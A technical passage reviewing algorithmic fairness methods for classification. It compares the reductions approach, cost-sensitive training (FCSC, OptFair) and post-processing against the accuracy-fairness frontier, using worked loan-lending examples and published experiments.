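In the worst case, with ν = 0.01 and B = 10, the violation could exceed its limit by 0.102 even with unlimited data, which for the lender would be a selection-rate gap of about 0.2. The proof allows up to 16B² · log(5)/ν² rounds for two groups, or about 26 million. Raising B to 100 would reduce the excess to about 0.01 but allow 2.6 billion rounds. However, the algorithm can stop much earlier because it measures its remaining shortfall in every round.

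Agarwal and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression and boosted decision trees on the Adult, COMPAS, law school and Dutch census datasets. On test data, it generally matched or beat reweighting the training data, relabelling some of it, and adjusting cut-offs after training. Most methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, although error rose noticeably on the Dutch census data.

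For users who don't want random decisions, "A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification" also offers a grid search, which trains one classifier for each of many penalty weights on unfairness and lets the user pick. For equal selection rates, the grid has one dimension with two groups and three with four groups. Equalised odds with four groups needs six. The paper considers the four-group grids too computationally demanding. The chosen classifier may be less accurate than the random mixture of classifiers or slightly exceed the fairness limit.

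### The exact learner is an assumption

The bound requires step 2 to find the classifier with the lowest weighted error in the class. Logistic regression minimises a surrogate loss instead, so the proof does not strictly cover the experiments.

An exact learner may be computationally infeasible even for linear classifiers. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (2023) explains that when no linear classifier is perfect and the data can have any distribution, even doing slightly better than guessing is computationally hard in the worst case. The difficulty remains with simple features. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) studies normally distributed features and boundaries that pass through the origin, with labels that an adversary may corrupt, and extends the analysis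 to fairness auditing.

Fairness limits can also make a learning problem computationally hard. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) proved that it takes exponential time in the worst case to find a classifier that nearly satisfies equalised odds and whose hinge loss, a convex surrogate for the error, is close to that of the best fair linear classifier. The result relies on a standard kind of assumption about the hardness of certain logic problems. Their proof builds a population in which group 1 contains a hard classification problem and group 0 contains only two kinds of people, arranged so that a classifier can be fair and have a low loss only if it solves group 1's problem. Real populations may be much easier than this constructed one.

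This is consistent with the simple cut-offs on the full frontier, because once p is known, a short calculation gives the best decision for each person. But learning p from data can be hard, and so can finding the best rule in a class that does not contain the ideal one.

Woodworth and colleagues also proved a bound for equalised odds, using a procedure that avoids mixtures during training. It trains a classifier under an approximate fairness limit on half the data, then uses the other half to adjust the classifier's decisions by group. The remaining unfairness does not depend on the model class's complexity, whereas without the adjustment it can be greater for larger classes. They concede that the training step is intractable for almost any interesting class. Their accuracy bound, like that of Agarwal and colleagues, is relative to the best fair classifier in the class.

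### The best mixture can still be dominated

Agarwal and colleagues write that their approach "is guaranteed to yield the most accurate fair classifier". Their theorem supports this only among mixtures of classifiers in the chosen class, and within the error the bound allows.

The lender with two yes-or-no features shows the difference. The two features match for everyone in group 1 and differ for everyone in group 0, so together they reveal the group. Suppose the lender uses linear classifiers with a separate weight for each band and each of the two features. For every such classifier,

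accuracy − 0.3 × (group 1's selection rate − group 0's) ≤ 0.6625.

Averaging preserves this inequality, so it also holds for every mixture, and no mixture with a gap of zero can exceed an accuracy of 0.6625. A linear classifier reaches this value by accepting the top two bands and the half of group 0's bottom band with the values "yes" and "no" for the two features.

The full frontier has an accuracy of 0.6875 at a gap of zero. A reductions run with unlimited data, a perfect learner and no optimisation error would still be 2.5 percentage points short of that accuracy, even though its guarantee would hold exactly.

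Proofs that training reaches a stationary point or a global optimum of a surrogate do not show how the trained classifier compares with all classifiers. That comparison requires knowing how far the best classifier in the model class falls short of the full frontier. This gap depends on the population and the class, and none of these proofs measures it.

### One point on the frontier, two different rules

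Even an exactly located class frontier does not show which applicants its classifiers accept. In the same example, another mixture also has an accuracy of 0.6625 and no gap. It always refuses applicants in the middle band who answer "no" to both features, and refuses those in the top band half the time. All of these applicants are in group 1.

| Rule | Accuracy | Gap | Accepted in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
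| Accept half of group 0's bottom band | 0.6625 | 0 | 75% |
| Refuse some of group 1's top two bands | 0.6625 | 0 | 50% |

The first rule gives extra loans to a quarter of group 0, while the second takes loans away from a quarter of group 1. Both rules have the same accuracy and unfairness, and a training method could return either.

### What the optimality condition says

For logistic loss plus λ times the squared covariance, calculus gives an exact condition for the best linear classifier. Let σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) be the function that turns a score into a predicted probability, and let

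c = (1/N) · Σ (A_i − Ā) · x_i

be the vector of covariances between the group and each feature. The covariance between the group and the score is then θᵀc. The classifier is optimal when the gradient is zero:

(1/N) · Σ (σ(θᵀx_i) − y_i) · x_i + 2λ(θᵀc) · c = 0.

The weights θ appear inside σ once for every person in the data, so the condition generally cannot be rearranged to give a formula for θ, and software has to find the weights step by step.

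Training does constrain some averages. If the features include a constant, the entry of c for that constant is zero, so the average predicted probability always equals the share of people with Y = 1, whatever λ is. For other features, the penalty introduces an error by design. Suppose homeowners are more common in group 1, which has higher scores on average. The classifier then predicts fewer repayments among homeowners than occur, by 2λ(θᵀc) times the entry of c for homeownership. But this shortfall is a total over many homeowners, so it does not determine which of them have a score above the cut-off.

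The group-blind lender's problem is small enough to solve. With a separate weight for each band, the predicted probabilities are:

| λ | Top | Middle | Bottom | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | top two bands |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.46 | top two bands |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.51 | everyone |

Raising λ from 0 to 10 changes the scores considerably but doesn't change any decisions. The bottom band gets loans only once λ passes about 23.7, and finding that value requires solving the condition. At λ = 30, the middle band has a higher score than the top band, so the scores no longer rank people by their chance of repaying.

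### Special cases with explicit solutions

Replacing logistic loss with squared error makes the optimality condition linear in the weights. Pérez-Suay, Laparra and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Kernel Learning*, use this to derive an explicit formula for fair regression, including a version for nonlinear models. They note that an earlier method based on logistic regression had no such solution.

The formula becomes especially simple if the features include the group and the only penalty is λ times the squared covariance. Apart from a constant that keeps the average score unchanged, the solution is

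fair score = ordinary score − A · λ · Cov(Y, A) / (1 + λ · Var(A)).

With a fixed cut-off on the fair score, this completely describes the classifier. It applies a separate cut-off to each group's ordinary score, and as λ grows, the distance between the two cut-offs approaches the difference between the groups' base rates.

The penalty can also fail to narrow the selection-rate gap. The lender's base rates are 0.625 and 0.50, so even the largest penalty lowers group 1's scores by only 0.0625 and raises group 0's by the same amount. The middle band in group 1 then scores 0.5375, still above the cut-off of 0.5, and the bottom band in group 0 scores 0.3625, still below it. No decision changes at any λ. The covariance falls to zero and training finds the global optimum, but the gap stays at 0.25.

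Woodworth and colleagues derive a similar formula for a relaxed version of equalised odds that involves only covariances. The best fair linear score again depends only on the ordinary score and the group. If the features, group and outcome are jointly Gaussian, the relaxed version is equivalent to equalised odds for linear predictors, and the best fair predictor under squared error is linear. But a yes-or-no outcome cannot be Gaussian, so this result applies to predicting a number, not to binary classification.

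Gaussian features can also make a trained classifier's behaviour predictable. In *Bias-inducing geometries* (2022), Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues model two overlapping Gaussian groups, each with its own linear rule for the true outcome. They let the numbers of people and features grow in a fixed ratio. A few quantities then determine each group's rates of correct and wrong decisions, including how closely the trained weights align with each group's true rule. Solving a small system of equations gives these quantities without training a classifier.

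The calculation covers ordinary training, training with reweighted losses, and a method that trains two coupled classifiers. It uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous, but the results match simulations. The calculation describes how classifiers typically behave on this artificial population, so a practitioner with real data would still have to examine the trained classifier.

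*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* also obtains an explicit trade-off, but it is for regression and uses the share of variance explained instead of accuracy.

### Is a description impossible?

Wilms and Heitz write that one cannot characterise the solutions that in-processing methods find, and call this "a standard limitation of in-processing approaches". This is mostly right about what training delivers. A training run returns weights and a pair of scores, and the usual proofs do not establish how the decisions depend on p or on the group. However, Wilms and Heitz's own theorem shows that every Pareto-optimal rule on the full frontier applies a cut-off to p in each group.

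As a statement about what anyone can know, it is too strong. The squared-error formula describes its classifier completely, and people can examine any trained classifier after the fact. Wilms and Heitz do this themselves with PF-SMG on Adult:

1. They trained an ordinary logistic regression on 5,000 people to estimate p.
2. They sorted the 40,222 people in the test set into 25 bins by estimated p.
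3. They calculated the share of each group in each bin to whom the PF-SMG classifier gave the positive decision.

For a classifier with a selection-rate gap of 0.05, this share rose from low to high at a lower p in group 0 than in group 1. PF-SMG produced something close to group-specific cut-offs, although the classifier did not use gender.

The rise was gradual rather than a sharp step. PF-SMG's linear classifiers do not randomize, so people in the same group with similar estimates of p must have received different decisions because of their other features. Errors in the estimates may explain part of this, since a sharp cut-off on the true p would also look gradual when plotted against an imperfect estimate.

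Such an examination describes one classifier on one dataset. Wilms and Heitz call their observation anecdotal, though they expect other methods to behave similarly. A perfectly sharp cut-off in each group would not prove that a classifier is optimal either, because many pairs of cut-offs are dominated. For example, the lender could accept only the top band in both groups. That rule has the same selection-rate gap as accepting the top two bands, 0.25, but its accuracy is 0.6625 instead of 0.7125.

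## Can training be made to reach the frontier over all classifiers?

The proofs for training methods compare a classifier only with others in its class. But the best rules on the full frontier have a known form, a cut-off on the success probability p in each group, and training can target that form. To do so, it must give wrong acceptances and wrong refusals different weights in each group. If every rule is allowed, a learner that minimises the total weighted error then finds a rule on the full frontier.

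### From cut-offs to error costs

Suppose a wrong acceptance in group a costs c_a and a wrong refusal costs 1 − c_a. Accepting someone with success probability p then has an expected cost of (1 − p) · c_a, and refusing them has an expected cost of p · (1 − c_a). Accepting is cheaper whenever p is above c_a, so c_a becomes the cut-off. Inserting the best cut-offs for equal selection rates gives these costs:

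| | Wrong acceptance | Wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1/2 + λ/(2π₁) | 1/2 − λ/(2π₁) |
| Group 0 | 1/2 − λ/(2π₀) | 1/2 + λ/(2π₀) |

For the lender who sees band and group, λ = 0.15 sets the loss in group 1 at 0.65 for a wrong acceptance and 0.35 for a wrong refusal, and reverses the two in group 0. In group 1's middle band, accepting an applicant gives an average loss of 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.26 and refusing gives 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21, so the learner refuses. In group 0's middle band, accepting gives 0.14 and refusing gives 0.39, so the learner accepts and arrives at the parity rule.

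Averaged over the population, the total cost of any classifier equals

½ · (error + λG) + a constant,

where G is the signed gap in selection rates and the constant does not depend on the classifier. The costs therefore replace the fairness penalty completely, and training needs no surrogate for the gap. It still needs one for the weighted error.

For equal opportunity, the same reasoning gives every wrong acceptance a cost of 1. A wrong refusal costs 1 − λ/π₁₁ in group 1 and 1 + λ/π₀₁ in group 0, where π_a1 is the share of the population in group a with the good outcome.

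Sharma and colleagues prove that for selection rates, values of λ from zero up to the larger group's population share cover the whole frontier. If the rule can use group membership, values up to the smaller group's share are enough. When λ equals that share, the smaller group's cut-off has reached 0 or 1, so the rule accepts everyone or nobody in that group, and the gap has closed or reversed. Below that value, none of the costs in the table is negative.

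For the lender, these costs are half the weights that the reductions approach uses, with δ = 2λ. The new element is the comparison with all rules instead of those in one class.

### Fair cost-sensitive classification

Zeng and colleagues turn this into an algorithm, Fair Cost-Sensitive Classification (FCSC). They prove that for each λ between zero and the value that closes the gap, the rule with the lowest total cost in the population is the most accurate one at its level of disparity. To meet a limit on the gap, the algorithm searches for λ:

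1. Estimate the group shares from the training data and calculate the costs for the current λ, starting at zero.
2. Train one classifier on each group's data with that group's costs.
3. Measure the signed gap between the groups. If the first gap is within the limit, stop.
4. Otherwise, search by bisection. Raise λ if the gap is still too large, lower it if the gap is smaller than necessary, and return to step 2 until the search interval is short enough.

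The pseudocode in the 2024 version of the paper swaps the two directions in step 4, but the paper's proof that the gap never grows as λ rises confirms the order given here. To trace a whole frontier, the algorithm instead raises λ in small steps until the gap changes direction.

Retraining a neural network at every step would be slow, so in their network experiments Zeng and colleagues trained for a quarter of the usual time with the initial costs and then changed λ 15 times while training continued. This is much faster, but the theorem is about a rule that minimises the cost at one fixed λ.

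They first tested FCSC on artificial data with normally distributed features, for which the best rule in each group is linear. Logistic regression could therefore represent it exactly. With 10,000 training cases and 5,000 test cases, the results for selection rates were:

| Limit on the gap | Best possible accuracy | FCSC accuracy | FCSC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.727 | 0.722 | 0.013 |
| 0.10 | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.100 |
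| 0.20 | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.200 |
| 0.30 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.300 |

FCSC almost reached the full frontier, but an ordinary logistic regression with its cut-offs moved after training gave the same accuracies and gaps to three decimal places. Changing the training brought no advantage over post-processing when the model class contained the best rule and data were plentiful.

The experiments on real data used Adult, COMPAS and law school records, a neural network with 32 hidden neurons, and 50 random splits. FCSC mostly kept the gap close to the limit set. On Adult, a limit of 0.08 led to an average gap of 0.079 on test data. On COMPAS, a limit of 0.06 led to an average of 0.087, compared with 0.062 for moving the cut-offs after training. With a limit of zero on Adult, the average was 0.017 for FCSC and 0.006 for moving the cut-offs.

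Zeng and colleagues compared FCSC with two other in-processing methods, adversarial training and a penalty based on a smooth (kernel density) estimate of the score distribution. FCSC had better trade-offs on COMPAS and comparable ones on Adult and the law school data. The kernel density method lost accuracy suddenly as the gap approached zero, and adversarial training never brought the gap close to zero. The comparison did not include the reductions approach, which solves nearly the same weighted problem as FCSC.

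These results support FCSC as a convenient way to request a particular gap. They are weaker evidence that it reaches the full frontier on real data, where the best possible accuracy is unknown. In the abstract of the published version, Zeng and colleagues describe all their methods as state of the art, but they specifically claim higher accuracy for their pre-processing method. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* also derives an in-processing method from the best rule, for several protected attributes at once.

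### OptFair: several classes and no access to the group

A lender who may not use the group in decisions can still use group-dependent costs during training. The lender trains one classifier on both groups, without the group as an input. The formula for the total cost holds for every classifier, so a rule that minimizes the total cost among all group-blind rules is on the group-blind frontier.

But the costs can become negative. The lender who sees only the band cannot start to close the gap until λ reaches 0.6, at which point a wrong refusal in group 1 has a cost of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. If the logistic loss is weighted by negative costs, it may have no minimum.

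Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, solve this problem with a method called OptFair, which also handles more than two classes. It gives every possible decision a reward that depends on the person's outcome and group. For the band-only lender at λ = 0.7, a correct decision earns 1, and an acceptance also loses λ/π₁ = 1.4 in group 1 or gains 1.4 in group 0:

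| Applicant | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, would repay | −0.4 | 0 |
| Group 1, would default | −1.4 | 1 |
| Group 0, would repay | 2.4 | 0 |
| Group 0, would default | 1.4 | 1 |

In the bottom band, 30 per cent of applicants would repay and one third are in group 1. Accepting them earns 0.3 + 1.4 × (2/3 − 1/3) = 0.767 on average, and refusing them earns 0.7, so they get loans. Applicants in the other bands also get loans, so the best parity rule for this lender is to lend to everyone.

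Adding the same constant κ to every reward makes them all positive without changing which decision is best. The training loss for one person is then

−Σ_i (reward_i + κ) · log(predicted probability of decision i).

Its minimum gives each decision a probability proportional to the decision's expected reward plus κ. With κ = 1.5, the bottom band has a 50.7 per cent probability of acceptance, which is above one half, so the classifier accepts it. A slight error in training could reverse that decision.

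With several classes and equal selection rates for each class, the best rule picks the class i with the highest value of

P(Y = i | x) + Σ_a λ_ia · (1 − r_a(x)/π_a),

where r_a(x) is the share of people with features x who are in group a. Each class has its own price for each group. If classes tie, the rule may need a lottery, so the result does not require p to vary smoothly.

OptFair adjusts the penalty weights on the fairness constraints during training, much as the reductions approach does, but it takes only a limited number of gradient steps on the loss in each round. Like the reductions approach, it outputs a random mixture of classifiers.

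#### What the convergence theorem compares

Zhang and colleagues write of OptFair and a post-processing version that "both methods converge to the optimal accuracy-fairness Pareto frontier". The theorem for the training version bounds error and violations in nearly the same way as the theorem for the reductions approach. Part of the optimisation error shrinks with one over the square root of the number of rounds. According to the bound, reducing that part to 0.01 would take about 4.4 million rounds with a price budget of 10, a limit of 0.05 and four constraints.

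The training theorem compares the trained classifier with the best fair classifier in a class H. Zhang and colleagues let H contain every group-blind randomised rule when they derive the best rule, but in the training theorem H contains only the classifiers that the chosen model can represent, and its complexity must be finite. The theorem therefore establishes convergence to the frontier for that class, which is the full group-blind frontier only if the model can represent the best rules.

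The bound for the post-processing version compares it with the best rule overall. The shortfall it allows depends on the errors in the estimated probabilities of outcome and group, so poor estimates, rather than a restrictive model class, weaken the guarantee.

#### Experiments and the binary case

Zhang and colleagues tested OptFair on Adult, ENEM (Brazilian school examination data), a newer census dataset called ACSIncome, and CelebA. Adult has two classes, and the other tasks have at least four. The models ranged from logistic regression to a deep image network. Zhang and colleagues report that OptFair achieved better trade-offs than four other in-processing methods, and that its advantage over competitors was clearer for training than for post-processing. On ENEM and ACSIncome, combining the two versions of OptFair generally gave results between those of the two versions alone.

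On Adult, accuracy sometimes rose as the classifier came closer to equalised odds. This cannot happen on a true frontier, because a fairness constraint cannot raise the highest achievable accuracy. Either the unconstrained classifier was not the most accurate in its class or the increase was due to chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to the removal of bias.

For two classes, the best rule reduces to the known group-blind cut-off, and the training method closely resembles the reductions approach with cross-entropy as the loss. The experiments left out that approach because it is designed for binary problems, so they do not show whether OptFair improves on it, even on Adult. OptFair provides a practical loss for group-blind training here, but no stronger guarantee about the full frontier.

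### When the conditions fail

If the **model class** does not contain the best rule, a learner that truly minimises the weighted error still reaches the class frontier for selection rates, as long as the signed gap has not changed direction. But the same λ can lead to a different point. For example, suppose the lender uses linear classifiers with two yes-or-no features that reveal the group only in combination. At λ = 0.15, the best rule overall has no gap, but the best linear classifier refuses only half of group 1's middle band, so it has a gap of 0.125 and an accuracy of 0.70.

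This classifier happens to be on the full frontier. Parity becomes optimal among linear classifiers only at λ = 0.3, where its accuracy is 0.6625 instead of 0.6875. The same method and class can therefore reach the full frontier at one gap and miss it at another, and the training results alone are not enough to tell which has happened.

**The loss.** Song and colleagues prove an inequality of the form

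ψ(shortfall in the real objective) ≤ shortfall in the surrogate objective,

where both shortfalls are relative to the best function of any kind. For the convex losses they study, ψ can be inverted exactly when the loss leads to the right decisions. Reducing the surrogate's shortfall to zero then also removes the real one. With an unsuitable loss, a real shortfall can remain however much data there is. Weighted logistic loss is suitable for the group-dependent costs, as long as they are positive. In a restricted class, however, the surrogate's shortfall may never reach zero, and the classifier with the lowest surrogate loss may not even be on the class frontier.

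A richer class of classifiers is more likely to contain the best rule, but it needs more data. A network that classifies every training case correctly has zero weighted error for any positive weights, so changing λ has no effect. For the lender, such a network's gap on the training data would be 0.125 at every λ, which is the difference between the groups' repayment rates, and the search for the right λ would fail. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues described the behaviour of their methods with finite samples as an open question.

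Fixed costs work when the fairness score is an average over people with weights that do not depend on the rule. The average benefit of a decision is such a score, even where the best rule accepts people below a cut-off. In the earlier example, where a loan harms a borrower who defaults, a penalty of 1.17 per unit of benefit makes a loan to a member of group 1 worth 1 − 1.17 = −0.17 if the person repays and −0.5 + 1.17 = 0.67 if the person defaults, so training would reward loans to group 1 members who default.

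Predictive values do not have this form, because the number of people accepted is in the denominator. If both groups must have the same predictive value v, and v is fixed in advance, the condition becomes E[d · (p − v)] = 0 in each group, which training can handle using costs. Finding the best rule with equal predictive values also requires a search over v, because the best rule for one value of v may not be the best overall.

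### Does this remove the standard limitation?

FCSC is a counterexample to Wilms and Heitz's broad claim that one cannot characterise the classifiers that in-processing methods find. If all four conditions hold and the optimisation succeeds, the classifier approaches a known cut-off in each group, and no other rule on the same features has a better trade-off. This characterisation comes from the theory of the full frontier, which determines the costs before training starts.

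The limitation remains for most practical uses. Zeng and colleagues could confirm that logistic regression could represent the best rules in their simulation because they had chosen the distribution. Someone training a network on COMPAS cannot make that check, and a small fairness gap and good accuracy are no substitute for it. The theorem tells them which rule training aims at, but they don't know how far the trained network is from it.

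## How far do trained frontiers fall short in practice?

To measure the shortfall, we can compare the trained frontier with rules that somebody has built and tested, or with an estimate of the full frontier. The tested rules could be, for example, separate cut-offs for each group on the scores of a good prediction model. No rule can lie beyond the full frontier, so if the tested rules dominate the trained frontier, the trained frontier falls short by at least the difference. Both comparisons depend on an estimate of the success probability p, and errors in that estimate affect them differently.

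Suppose the lender's model recognises the top band but cannot tell the middle band from the bottom one. It is calibrated, which means that among people with the same score, the share who repay equals the score. It gives the top band 0.8 and everyone else 0.45 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 0. A second model separates all three bands but is overconfident, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 instead of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Calculating the frontier from each model's own probabilities gives:

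| Probabilities used | Best accuracy at a gap of 0.25 | Best accuracy at a gap of zero |
|---|---|---|
| True p | 0.7125 | 0.6875 |
| Coarse but calibrated | 0.6625 | 0.6375 |
| Overconfident | 0.8125 | 0.7625 |

The coarse model's estimate of the frontier is 5 percentage points too low, so a classifier that separates the bands would seem to beat the limit. The overconfident model's estimate is 7.5 to 10 points too high, so even the best possible classifier would seem to fall short of it.

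Testing the rules on real outcomes corrects only the overconfidence. The overconfident model leads to the same decisions as the true p, so its rules would have measured accuracies of 0.7125 and 0.6875. The coarse model's rules would still be 5 points less accurate.

### PF-SMG against separate cut-offs

Wilms and Heitz compared PF-SMG, the algorithm that improves a list of linear classifiers, with rules that apply a separate cut-off to each group. They built the reference frontier from the logistic regression they had trained on 5,000 people from Adult. They paired each of 100 cut-offs for one group with each of 100 for the other, measured the accuracy and selection-rate gap of all 10,000 rules on the 40,222 people in the test set, and kept the non-dominated rules.

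They ran PF-SMG on the same split, with Liu and Vicente's own code and settings. The reference frontier clearly dominated PF-SMG's.

Wilms and Heitz explain the difference using plots of decisions against the estimated p, where the reference rules switch sharply from refusal to acceptance and PF-SMG's classifiers switch gradually. They conclude that PF-SMG approximates group-specific cut-offs without using group membership as an input, but loses accuracy because its cut-offs are not sharp. They reject the idea that the reference rules do better because they use group membership, since knowing the group does not help at the most accurate end of the frontier.

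The blurring is weak evidence because the estimated p comes from the reference's own logistic regression. The reference rules are cut-offs on that score, so they have to look sharp, while any classifier that weighs the features differently has to look blurred, however good it is. If the plot had used a PF-SMG classifier's scores instead, the reference rules would have looked blurred. The difference in accuracy on real outcomes is stronger evidence.

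That difference is slightly exaggerated, because Wilms and Heitz chose the reference cut-offs on the test set, where some do well by luck. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose 3 per cent of the test set, about 1,200 people, have scores between 0.45 and 0.50. Moving a single cut-off across all of them changes the number of correct decisions by a random amount with a standard deviation of about √1,200, or 35 decisions, which is 0.09 per cent of the test set. Picking the best of many cut-offs could therefore add about a tenth of a percentage point to the difference. Choosing them on separate data would remove the problem.

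The argument about the group holds only at the most accurate end of the frontier. At a gap of 0.05, the reference rules benefit from using the group, and the experiment does not separate this benefit from the effect of poor optimisation. The two could be separated with a group-blind reference whose cut-off depends on how common each group is among people with the same features.

The evidence that PF-SMG falls short is convincing at the high-accuracy end of the frontier. The ordinary logistic regression is also linear and minimises PF-SMG's first objective, so if both methods had the same features, a converged PF-SMG run would have a very similar classifier on its list. Errors in the estimated p do not weaken this conclusion, since a more accurate model would move the reference frontier further out. But they leave the distance to the full frontier unknown, and a logistic regression trained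 on 5,000 people is probably not the best available model for Adult.

### Eleven thousand models

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) made the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale, with 11,000 models trained on six datasets. Five of the datasets come from the American Community Survey and cover 0.6 to 2.3 million people each, with tasks such as predicting income, employment and health insurance coverage. The sixth is a survey of medical spending. In the main experiments, Cruz and Hardt compared four racial groups and measured unfairness as the largest difference between any two groups in true or false positive rates.

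They argue that two errors in earlier studies made post-processing look worse than it is. One is comparing rules that are not equally fair. Post-processing usually enforces exact equality, while most in-processing methods leave some gap. In the lender example, the parity rule has an accuracy of 0.6875, and the best rule with a gap of 0.10 has an accuracy of 0.6975. Both rules are on the full frontier, so the second rule's higher accuracy is not evidence of a better method.

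Studies also go wrong when the methods they compare start from different underlying models. Suppose an in-processing method uses all three bands and finds the parity rule, which has an accuracy of 0.6875, while post-processing the coarse model reaches only 0.6375. The difference of 5 percentage points comes from better scores, since moving the cut-offs on those scores after training would also give 0.6875.

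Their remedy is unprocessing. It takes the scores of a model trained for fairness and chooses the cut-offs in each group that give the highest accuracy, without regard to fairness. For the lender's two models this gives accuracies of 0.7125 and 0.6625, which shows that one set of scores is better than the other. The full procedure for each dataset was:

1. Train 20 methods with 50 random settings each. The methods are gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression, alone or combined with two pre-processing and three in-processing methods. Two of the in-processing methods are the versions of the reductions approach.
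2. Unprocess all 1,000 models on validation data and pick the most accurate one.
3. Choose new cut-offs for that one model, also on validation data, for a series of limits on unfairness in steps of 0.01.
4. Compare the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on test data.

The third step is a linear programme. Moving a group's cut-off traces its ROC curve of false and true positive rates, and randomising between cut-offs reaches every point in the curve's convex hull. The programme picks one such point for each group to minimise overall error, while keeping the difference between any two groups within the limit for both rates. Exact equality requires the same point for every group, which usually means randomising in some of them. In one example from the paper, a limit of 0.05 was already loose enough to make randomising unnecessary.

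On every dataset, the curve from this single model matched or dominated all the original models, within 95 per cent confidence intervals. Some of the best of the 1,000 models will have scored well on the test data by chance, whereas Cruz and Hardt had fixed the post-processed model and its cut-offs beforehand. Chance therefore favoured the original models over the curve, which makes this result more reliable than the comparison with PF-SMG, where chance favoured the reference.

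Fairness training may still be useful. Plain gradient boosting produced the most accurate unprocessed model on only two of the five census tasks. On two others, the most accurate was gradient boosting trained on data from a pre-processing method that removes correlations with the protected attribute, and on the fifth it was gradient boosting trained with the grid-search version of the reductions approach. Cruz and Hardt infer that these methods helped by finding more accurate scores. They offer computing time as one possible explanation, since some fairness methods use far more of it. The version of the reductions approach that returns a random mixture took about ten times as long as plain gradient boosting.

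The experiments covered only tabular data and methods with ready-made software, so they left out PF-SMG. The result may differ on photographs, where a network has to learn its own features. Sakata and Fukuchi found that GFB, which accounts for the later change of cut-offs when training its scores, did better on CelebA than moving the cut-offs of an ordinary network. They did not unprocess the two sets of scores, so better scores in general may explain part of the difference. Using the post-processed rules also requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision.

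Cruz and Hardt left out two datasets that many studies of trained frontiers use. COMPAS has measurement errors and features that leak the outcome. German credit has data from 1973 to 1975 on only 1,000 people, and coding errors make it impossible to recover each person's sex.

Cruz and Hardt's experiments compare methods only with one another, so all 1,000 models could fall short of the full frontier. Hardt and colleagues proved that post-processing is close to optimal when the scores are close to the true p in squared error. Cruz and Hardt conjecture that gradient boosting probably comes that close on tabular data. If the scores are too coarse, the post-processed curve is below the full frontier. The methods would still rank the same, but there would be more room for improvement than there appears to be.

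### An upper bound on what any classifier can do

Wang and colleagues estimate how much trained classifiers could still improve. They use "aleatoric discrimination" for the part of the trade-off that no classifier can avoid, and "epistemic discrimination" for a classifier's distance from that limit. More data or better training can reduce only epistemic discrimination.

They describe a classifier by the probability of each decision for each combination of group and outcome. With two groups this takes eight numbers, and accuracy and the usual fairness gaps follow from them. It is harder to know which sets of eight numbers a real classifier could have, so they use a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. It implies that in any betting game about people's groups and outcomes, a player who sees only the classifier's decisions cannot win more on average than a player who sees the features.

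The lender example shows how this rules out impossible classifiers. The accuracy limits of Chai and colleagues allow a true positive rate of 0.8 and a true negative rate of 0.6 in both groups, although no rule achieves these rates. At these rates, 50 per cent of applicants in group 1 would be repayers whom the lender accepts, and 22.5 per cent would be defaulters whom it refuses. In a game that awards 4 for every correct acceptance and 6 for every correct refusal, a player who follows the supposed classifier would win an average of 0.5 × 4 + 0.225 × 6 = 3.35 per applicant.

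A player who sees the bands does best by accepting the top band (0.8 × 4 = 3.2) and refusing the bottom one (0.7 × 6 = 4.2). In the middle band, either choice wins 2.4. The average is 0.5 × 3.2 + 0.25 × 2.4 + 0.25 × 4.2 = 3.25. This is the highest average possible with these features, so no classifier that uses them can reach 3.35.

The algorithm of Wang and colleagues looks for games of this kind automatically:

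1. Find the eight numbers with the highest accuracy that meet the fairness limit and are possible in every game found so far.
2. Search for the game in which these numbers exceed the possible winnings by most.
3. Add that game to the list and return to the first step. Stop when no game rules the numbers out, or after 20 rounds.

In the first round, before any games were on the list, the bound was close to 100 per cent accuracy at every fairness limit, so nearly all of the tightening comes from adding games. If the search misses a game, the bound is higher than necessary but still valid. The method can also bound group-blind rules, because the features need not include the protected attribute.

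Wang and colleagues compared this bound for equalised odds with the reductions approach and FairProjection, a post-processing method. Starting from a classifier close to the most accurate one, both methods came close to the bound on Adult and COMPAS at all levels of fairness. They remained effective when they started from weaker classifiers. Wang and colleagues conclude that further methods for such datasets will bring diminishing returns.

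This conclusion applies to an unusual situation in which the dataset is treated as the entire population. To eliminate sampling error, Wang and colleagues trained the methods on the whole dataset, tested them on data from the same dataset, and calculated the probabilities of group and outcome from its frequencies. The experiment shows that the methods can solve the optimisation problem almost perfectly with complete information about the population, but it does not measure how close they come to the frontier on new people.

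The frequencies would also poorly estimate the limit for new people. If a combination of features occurs only once in the data, its frequency of good outcomes is 0 or 1, which makes the person look perfectly predictable and the bound too high. Merging rare combinations avoids this but discards information, so the bound could be too low for a classifier that uses the original features.

Results close to the bound can also be poor. When Wang and colleagues erased more of one group's data, the accuracy of the reductions approach fell along with the bound.

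### Estimating the frontier from probabilities alone

Sharma and colleagues estimate the full frontier without features and without training a fair classifier. They need only each person's group and a soft label, which is the person's success probability p. For selection rates, the method works as follows:

1. Divide the people at random into two parts.
2. Use the first part to estimate the group shares π_a. For a given λ, calculate each group's best cut-off from these shares, and replace values below 0 or above 1 with 0 or 1.
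3. Apply these cut-offs to the second part. Each acceptance adds 1 − p to the expected number of errors and each refusal adds p. The shares of people above the cut-offs give the selection-rate gap.
4. Search for the λ that brings the gap within the desired limit. Start in the middle of the possible range, move to the upper half if the gap is too large and to the lower half if it has changed direction, and repeat. Every λ on the way adds a point to the frontier.

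The printed pseudocode reverses the direction of this search, as the pseudocode for FCSC does.

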